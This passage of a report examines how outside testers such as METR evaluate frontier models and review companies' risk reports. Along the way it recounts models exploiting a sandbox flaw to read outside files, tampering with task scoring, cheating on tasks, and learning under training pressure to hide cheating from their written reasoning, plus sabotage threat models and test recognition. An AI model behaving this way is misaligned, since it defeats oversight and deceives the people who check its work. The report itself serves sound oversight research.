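METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good example of the terms for outside testing in 2026. Before Anthropic released the model on September 1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the API, which lets programs send requests to the model, and could read the model's reasoning. It ran three tests. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In Sunlight, a model does open-ended research and writes a report on it. The third test measures how well a model reasons about conceptual arguments.

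METR said these tests complemented its main evidence, most of which came from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities, and arranged an interview with an employee. METR also used a source it was not allowed to disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on the speedrun than Anthropic's earlier public models, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically on similar tasks. The model performed below expert level on the two tests that demand more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but expected it to speed up researchers noticeably.

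METR had reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June, but from different evidence. For that assessment, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received only a little extra information from Anthropic. It had hoped to set an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly, but Mythos 5 succeeded at too many tasks, including some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR wrote that it would need harder tasks to find the limit by testing alone, and that greater confidence would require more time, evaluations and information from the developer. In September METR got more information, so its conclusion depended more on whether Anthropic's figures were accurate and complete.

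METR wrote the first draft of its September summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it. METR had final approval, so it could refuse wording it thought misleading, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed. METR accepted no payment. The published summary describes the speedrun result as consistent with an above-trend rise in some of the skills that AI research requires, a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to leave out.

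Anthropic left that detail out of its executive summary. In the summary, it rated the risk from automated AI research as low, described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends, and said METR's findings were consistent with this assessment. That fairly describes METR's overall conclusion, but METR had also written that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake METR's test for an independent check of Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold.

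METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 later that month on much the same terms, running five tests in ten business days. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) gave Anthropic its observations on September 23, and the model was released 47 days later, on November 9. That left Anthropic plenty of time to act on them, but METR had tested an early snapshot of the model. METR referred readers who wanted a broader view to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had seen far more internal information.

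### Why short tests make models look safer

A short deadline barely weakens a positive result in a danger test, because one success is enough proof. For example, during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it. But a convincing negative result takes many attempts under varied conditions, and a short deadline leaves no time for most of them.

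Testers spend part of any access period connecting the model to their tools, fixing errors and learning how to prompt it. Suppose this takes three days, and the team can then read 20 long transcripts a day. It would read 140 transcripts with ten days of access but only 40 with five, so halving the access would cut the evidence by more than two thirds.

Suppose the model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no example in *n* transcripts is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 24% for 140 transcripts and about 67% for 40. The team with five days will therefore probably report that it found nothing. That report would be accurate, but a model that millions of people use could still produce the behaviour thousands of times a day.

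A short deadline also weakens elicitation, because testers usually find better prompts, tools and scaffolding as they work. A determined attacker can keep improving their methods for months after release.

Suspicious results also need follow-up. A tester who finds a strange transcript on the last afternoon has no time to repeat the run, rule out a software error and work out what the model was doing. A careful tester will describe the finding as preliminary or leave it out. Companies generally release a model unless the evidence shows that it has crossed a threshold, so an unresolved suspicion usually does not prevent release.

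Some errors instead overstate a model's capability. Training on similar tasks can raise a model's score above what its ordinary performance would justify, as METR suspected with the speedrun. Testers can also make up for lack of time by extrapolating from earlier models or using the company's own longer tests. Extrapolation works as long as progress is smooth, but it would miss the sudden jump that testers most want to catch. The company's results can help only if the company ran the right tests and shared everything relevant.

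### Reports that come after the decision

A report published after a model's release may still describe tests that the company finished beforehand, as Google said of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In that case, the company's managers could use the results before release, but customers, governments and independent researchers could point out a weak test or a bad inference only after the model was already in use.

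If testing finishes after a model's release, even the managers have to decide on the release without the results. A bad result can then lead only to new restrictions or a withdrawal, and both are harder than delaying the release. Customers may have built products on the model, and misuse may already have happened. If the company has let people download the model's weights, it cannot recall them. An unfavourable conclusion would also show that the company was wrong to release the model, so the employees who write a late report have a reason to read ambiguous results generously.

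Outside testers who start early have to test an unfinished version, while those who wait for the final version have little time before launch. A company can avoid both problems by delaying the finished model's release while outsiders test it, but each week of delay costs revenue and gives competitors time to catch up. After the release of Gemini 3, thezvi suggested a cheaper step, in which outside testers named by the company could confirm the basic facts on release day, including that they had no alarming objection, and publish their detailed reports later.

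## Readers compare the reports with their own numbers, 2025 and 2026

Anyone can check part of a safety report without the company's help. If a company publishes a test score and a conclusion, a reader can judge whether the conclusion follows from the score. The reader can also look up how human experts did on the same test and whether another team got a higher score from the same model. These checks don't show whether the published scores are accurate or whether the company left others out. Finding that out requires access to the company's files, which a few outside reviewers began to get in October 2025.

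In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his own websites, compared results and conclusions for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he accepted the published results but questioned the companies' reasoning. He argued that the models often seemed to perform well, especially in biology and hacking, and that the companies usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. He also thought that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were, and that readers had too little information to tell by how much.

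### OpenAI's o3 and biological weapons

In the system card for *Deep research*, OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for biology as helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, and requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at that level. In April 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 had not reached the threshold. But OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. The card gives results from four tests.

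| Test | Human scores | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None reported | Above 20% at every stage, in a version trained not to refuse |
| 350 multiple-choice questions on problems in virology experiments | Average 40% | Above the average |
| 108 faulty laboratory protocols to correct in the model's own words | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Below the consensus in every version, and below the median in all but one |
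| Questions that depend on hands-on experience | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat the experts on the last three tests. This overstates the results, since most versions of o3 did worse than the median scientist at correcting protocols. His main objection still holds, because OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the four results or which scores would have put o3 over the threshold. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the protocol test determined OpenAI's conclusion.

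The missing step is from what the model knows to what a novice could do with it. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests on the earlier o1-preview, examined whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice. A model that fails a test easier than the real task probably can't do the real task. If it passes, or if the test is harder than the real task, the result doesn't rule anything out. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific had published no examples of the questions on hands-on knowledge, so the critique could not establish exactly how hard they were.

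OpenAI has a partial defence in its own results. GPT-4o, released a year before o3, also scored above the human average on the virology test, and few people thought it could guide a novice through making a weapon. Beating the human average on that test is therefore poor evidence of danger, but this also means the test could not help to show that o3 was safe.

The format of the virology test also hid o3's progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) pointed out that OpenAI had asked models to pick a single right answer, and that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct option. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation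 because SecureBio had not yet published it. In the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

OpenAI had better evidence for its conclusion on hacking. The company wrote that neither o3 nor o4-mini could "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking contests, but it did not define "sufficiently". o3 solved 59% of the problems when given 12 attempts at each, and Stein-Perlman noted that Deep Research had reached 70%. But OpenAI also tested models on two simulated attacks on computer networks. No model completed either one alone or with hints, and o3 succeeded only when the testers gave it part of the solution code. These failures are easier to interpret because the simulations resemble the harmful task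 and one was deliberately simple.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tasks of two to eight hours

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concluded that the model could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Part of the evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to a human expert. On a subset of these tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version, Sonnet 3.6. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset.

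The older model therefore scored twice as high in METR's tests as the newer one did in Anthropic's. The gap between the two teams' scores (0.30) was ten times the gap between the two models' scores (0.03), so Anthropic's result may reflect its test set-up more than the model's limits. Anthropic wrote that its infrastructure differed from METR's and that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that there might be a good reason for the difference, but thought Anthropic should have explained it. Anthropic also did not say what RE-Bench score would have led it to conclude that the model could do the longer tasks, so it did not show why a score of 0.24 would mean a limit of two hours.

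Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. It later scored single attempts, which such a model would fail nine times out of ten. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. Single attempts better measure what a model does reliably, but several attempts are more informative about danger when an attacker can try repeatedly and keep whatever works. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about using single attempts.

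Companies vary the number of attempts they give models, even within one report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI gave models 12 attempts at hacking problems but often only one at tasks related to self-improvement, and it used the consensus of 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions. The institute also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested versions without safety training, but neither reported fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous task.

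Meta's hacking tests show how much elicitation can affect a model's score. Meta concluded from low scores that its models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers reran the tests but let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think Meta's model was dangerous. Meta's conclusion was true, but its tests were not good evidence for it.

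### Gemini 2.5 Pro without the human scores

Google DeepMind placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its danger threshold for biological and other weapons on the grounds that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company mentioned open-ended testing by people who tried to get dangerous help from the model, but shared no details. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests, but compared them only with the scores of earlier Gemini models.

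Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the virology comparison favors the model because the humans had taken a harder version of the test. Google's chart showed modest progress over the previous Gemini, but the comparison with humans puts the model at or above expert level on all six tests. The multiple-choice tests therefore cannot support Google's conclusion. The open-ended testing might, but outsiders can't judge it because they haven't seen the evidence.

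As with OpenAI, the conclusion about hacking was stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the hard challenges, and Stein-Perlman thought its scores were low enough to suggest it lacked dangerous abilities. But the model had crossed an "early warning" line, which Google uses to signal that a successor might soon reach the threshold itself. Google did not define the warning line or the threshold in terms of scores.

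Outside testers can fill some of these gaps. SecureBio has published its own pre-release assessment of an OpenAI model. It includes human specialists' scores beside the model's, though the specialists often answered only some of the questions.

xAI did give a reason for its conclusion, but the reason had little to do with its tests. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". It then assessed the risk of malicious use as generally low, "given the strong existing nonproliferation and counterproliferation regimes". xAI was relying on governments to stop an attacker whom its model had helped. That argument would apply equally to a far more capable model, so no biology score could ever count against it.

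### Scoring reports against a checklist

Stein-Perlman described his examples of poor elicitation as "cherry-picked", because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis. Other researchers have since compared reports systematically by scoring what companies disclose.

Reed and colleagues assessed the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of the time. They used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, which some of them had helped write. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the company had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies so that they could object.

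Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly for at least one test, and 8 of those fully. Individual tests met fewer. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its protocol test but 8 of 22 for its long questions on biological weapons. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

None of the companies met the other seven criteria. None published an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last omission, which is also the hardest to justify on security grounds. A company would not help an attacker by revealing that a score of, say, 60% on a virology test would have triggered stronger safeguards. Reed and colleagues suggested that companies may instead omit these results because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together and find it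 hard to set rules in advance. They therefore asked companies for an indicative list of worrying results, which a company could still revise. They also proposed that a third party read any elicitation details that must stay secret and publicly attest that the company had followed good practice.

The comparison covers only three reports and one area of risk. It also leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended attempts to elicit dangerous help, which may have been the better evidence in Google's case.

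Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the circumstances of testing more broadly in *Audit Cards*. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by companies and outside testers, on nine features, giving 2 points for comprehensive information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Feature | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
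| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how testers were chosen and paid) | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the facts a reader needs to discount a reassuring result. Only 7 of the 20 specified what resources the testers had, such as computing power, time or level of access to the model. Only three included anything about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and that information was usually about the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. Outside testers' reports did not always score higher than companies' reports. METR's report on o1 averaged 0.78, while OpenAI's card for the model averaged 0.89.

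Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly the reports described the testing, not how good the testing was. A team that reported having no review process, and justified this, would get full marks for review. A high score therefore means readers have what they need to judge the evidence, though the evidence itself may be bad.

The 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index cover much more than testing, including corporate structure, whistleblowing policies and military contracts. The seven reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

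The index is seriously limited as a measure of honesty because, as the institute acknowledges, it could not verify companies' claims and had to "assume official reports are truthful". A company that invented impressive test results would get a better grade than one that honestly published very little. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information, its highest grade, shows that it discloses more than its competitors, but not that its disclosures match its files. The index is better at identifying companies that have given the public almost nothing to check.

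### What does "four times as productive" mean?

In April 2026 a reader found a number in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that was hard to interpret. According to a staff survey, the model had made employees about four times as productive. The company used the figure in judging whether AI was dramatically speeding up its own research, which it defined as doubling the overall pace of AI progress. It concluded that the gain in staff productivity would have to be about ten times larger than observed to reach that point.

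*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists several things the employees might have been estimating. "Four times" might mean that AI was as useful as having every employee think, write and attend meetings at four times the speed. It might mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many staff, which is a much smaller gain because extra people cannot always divide up a job. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That could also be a much smaller gain, since people use AI for low-value jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question it asked.

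The conclusion depends on which meaning is used. In Redwood's rough model, if staff work *X* times faster with the same computing power, research on AI methods speeds up by *X* to the power 0.55. For *X* = 4, that is about 2.15. In the model, two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, so the overall pace rises to about ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75 times, which is close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. On the same assumptions, staff would need to work about 5.3 times faster to reach the threshold, not 40 times.

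The exponent is a guess, and the post's author found anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Those values would multiply the overall pace by between 1.3 and 2.1, so even a precise survey would not settle whether a fourfold gain crosses the threshold. The author also doubted that the gain was fourfold in the strong sense, and guessed that it was equivalent to employees working about 1.55 times faster. With the middle exponent, this would raise the overall pace by only about 18%. Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, but the survey as published did little to support it. Redwood Research asked the company to publish the question and how long people had spent on it, to state its own view of the gain, or to let a third party run the survey. If Anthropic thought the survey meant little, it could say so or leave it out.

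### Safeguards without a finding of danger

The best reply to the criticism of the biology tests is that a company can treat its model as dangerous without proving that it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI adopted the same approach later that year. A company that does this no longer has to argue from ambiguous scores that its model is safe. If the model turns out not to be dangerous, it will have refused some requests unnecessarily and the company will have paid for filters it did not need.

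Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the stronger safeguards, so it still had to argue that the model was not dangerous enough to need them. It reported that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous, and that Anthropic had mostly not explained what the thresholds meant. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had warned that one set of biology tests had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. It used those tests again for the Claude 4 models without repeating the warning.

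Anthropic has since extended the precaution to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model in the same mid-range line. It released the model with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the company's label for a level of chemical and biological ability. Readers no longer have to accept a claim that the model is too weak to help an attacker, but they do have to accept that the protections work. Protections of this kind include the classifiers that Anthropic left off on its feedback platforms for almost a year.

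Precaution also works better for some dangers than for others. A filter can block questions about viruses without affecting most customers. No comparable filter would stop a company's own model from speeding up its research, because the company wants that help. For automated research, Anthropic and its competitors still depend on arguments about what their models can't do, and Redwood found those arguments hard to follow.

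### Results that companies could have kept quiet

Companies also publish findings that make them or their models look bad. OpenAI's system card for o3 includes METR's discovery that the model tampered with the scoring of one task in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer so that its program seemed to run faster.

Google published a more surprising result in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's longer report describes what happened when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Developers and outside testers read this reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating, so a model that learns not to mention its cheating there becomes harder to supervise.

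*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a small training run that Google examined, which was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model continued to mention its cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

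This is useful evidence about training, and Google could probably have left it out without anyone noticing. Publishing it shows that the company does not suppress every embarrassing result. But the admission carried fairly little risk, because it concerned a small run, not a model Google was selling. It reveals little about how Google would treat a result that threatened the release of its best model. Readers also can't see what a company decides not to admit, so a few candid passages are weak evidence that the rest of a report is complete.

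Even a candid company can't report what it hasn't measured. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any model available in October 2026, which makes its reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

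## Outside reviewers read the unredacted risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft of a risk report on its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. METR had tested models for AI companies before, but this time its main job was to check a company's argument, with access to evidence the public could not see. By May 2026, METR had published reviews of three Anthropic documents. It agreed each time that the risk was very low, but in the third review it also found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

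The first two documents cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes much of a company's code could plant a security hole in it or distort the results of safety research. The third covers the risk that AI dangerously speeds up scientific research by automating it.

### How METR reviews a report

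METR reads the unredacted report and other internal material, then questions the company in writing. It gives each of the report's main claims three scores. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, and whether it could easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the company is as confident as the evidence warrants. The third score records whether METR agrees with the claim, based on the report or other evidence.

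METR scores information and rigour as "sufficient" if it finds at most minor problems. A "significant" issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion. A "critical" flaw is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. The scale therefore mixes the quality of an argument with METR's own view of the risk. If METR believes a conclusion for other reasons, it can find the argument inadequate without calling any flaw critical, as it did in May 2026. METR did not use the "critical" label in any of the three reviews.

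METR judges redactions by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR accepts the company's public reason for removing it.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any removed passage bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

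Materiality matters most for trust, because removing one passage that contains the main weakness in a company's case could mislead readers more than removing a dozen trivial ones. But the criteria apply only to text that the company wrote and then removed, so they don't cover facts it never put in the report.

These reviews are also narrower than a full investigation, because METR criticised Anthropic's case and did not build its own.

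### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025

Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from the two models "very low but not negligible". It went through nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

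METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the private evidence behind its assessment. Anthropic shared an internal team's critique of the report, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

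METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that outsiders cannot easily test. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its measured abilities. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic made an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. The method could be powerful with more interviews, because a company that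 had given false answers would need many employees to tell the same false story.

The checklist did expose one mistake. Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning misleading, as it did in Google's small training run. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been. Staff had misunderstood one another about how the training worked. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report and later published information about the issue in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

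METR found the error by asking how Anthropic knew its first answer was correct. Nothing suggests that anyone lied. The answer matched what the people giving it believed, so a reviewer who had only compared the draft with the company's stated beliefs would have found no discrepancy.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Much of the drop came from changes Anthropic made to its report in response to METR. One of the remaining significant issues was that Opus 4 might recognise tests without showing it in its reasoning, which would make Anthropic's alignment tests less informative than the company claimed. METR only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals, but it judged that the evidence for the most important parts of the argument, taken together, was rigorous enough to support the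 conclusion.

METR found the redactions justified and correctly marked. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Only the information about differences between models was material to METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model with a reassuring record in public use. To support this, it gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. METR could not directly verify the estimate, and the public had to rely on METR's judgment of it.

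When METR announced the review, it said that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the process. Anthropic supplied almost all the answers to the questions METR chose, so a dishonest company could have selected harmless samples or denied knowing about a problem, and METR would have had few ways to find out.

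### OpenAI's gpt-oss, October 2025

The same month, METR (2025) described a much narrower review it had done for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to release the weights of the model, gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could retrain it for harmful purposes. Before the release, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This took a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

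METR read a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had already had the same kind of training. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve its tests or add new ones, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one of the nine only partly addressed. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold. By METR's count, o3 had beaten the experts on every one of four biology tests except the one on correcting laboratory protocols. METR therefore wanted to know why OpenAI used that test and what score would count as reaching the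 threshold.

OpenAI replied that the protocol test measured an ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure, and that it made the overall decision through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Pre-registration is meant to stop people from changing a threshold after they have seen the results, but outsiders cannot check this without a copy of the original thresholds.

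OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a passage about differences between the draft paper and the published version. The passage was part of METR's account of how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. METR removed the passage, disclosed the edit, and said its conclusions had not changed.

Anthropic let METR judge a whole argument and its conclusion, while OpenAI wanted technical advice. But OpenAI got that advice before releasing its model and changed some of its experiments as a result. Anthropic had already released its models when METR reviewed the reports about them.

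### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR received the report on February 11, 2026, asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3.

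METR published separate reviews of the two versions. METR (2026) recommended reading the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing both avoided a weakness of the October review, which covered only a report that METR had already helped to improve.

The report contained five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels, and thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. But it agreed that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, and the passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Several facts that did change METR's assessment came from Anthropic's answers and were missing even from the unredacted report.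 METR did not review whether each of these facts belonged in the public text.

One of these facts was about the environments in which Anthropic trains its models. An environment is a set of tasks with a scoring system that rewards success, and a badly designed one might teach a model to seek power. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 examine each environment and score this danger from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. According to a footnote in the public report, the scan failed on "a small minority of environments". METR learned privately that this was 4%, and that people had done a basic check of the unscanned environments and found nothing to suggest they were worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

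The size of the gap matters because the failures may not have been random. If unusually complicated environments were more likely to cause the scanner to fail, the missing 4% could include some of the environments most worth checking. The human check reduced this concern, and Anthropic would have made a stronger public case by mentioning that check.

The public report says that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time in a test of whether it could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR, but not readers of the public report, that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

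METR's scores for Anthropic's four main claims were as follows. It scored the information as sufficient for all four in both versions.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour, February 11 | Agreement, February 11 | Agreement, March 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree | Agree |
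| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree | Agree |

Most of the second claim's value depends on the third, because finding no evidence of bad goals is reassuring only if the model could not have concealed them. METR agreed that the tests had found no such evidence, but was uncertain whether they would have detected bad goals if the model had them.

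METR had two reasons for its doubt. It expected the model to recognise that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. When METR measured how long a task each model could complete, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR warned that neither set of results was a rigorous comparison between the models. It regarded the known misbehaviour as much less serious than a consistent dangerous goal, but tests that missed this misbehaviour might also have missed something worse.

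After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main possible source of bad goals, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not stated in clear enough, testable terms which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR also dropped a question about a test that Anthropic had called too poorly elicited to trust. The original report gave no score for the test. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low, then added information to the revised version.

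Anthropic returned the revision six days after receiving METR's draft, which was long enough to clarify an argument but not to do much new research. When METR reviewed the revised version, it kept its objections about evaluation awareness and again asked for more direct measurements of what the model can work out without writing down its reasoning.

Overall, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities.

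### The survey of 16 employees

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, because the model had become too good for most of the company's automated tests. Anthropic had treated a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks as evidence that a model could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. In another test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding Anthropic's threshold of 300 times, which the company equated with 40 hours of expert work.

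Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical employees. It asked them whether better tools and scaffolding could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the sabotage report, "0 of 16" believed this was possible.

Five of the 16 had first answered differently. The numbers changed as follows.

| | Already possible | Likely within three months | Unlikely (below 50%) | No direct answer |
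|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| As the sabotage report gave them | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| As METR corrected them in spring 2026 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

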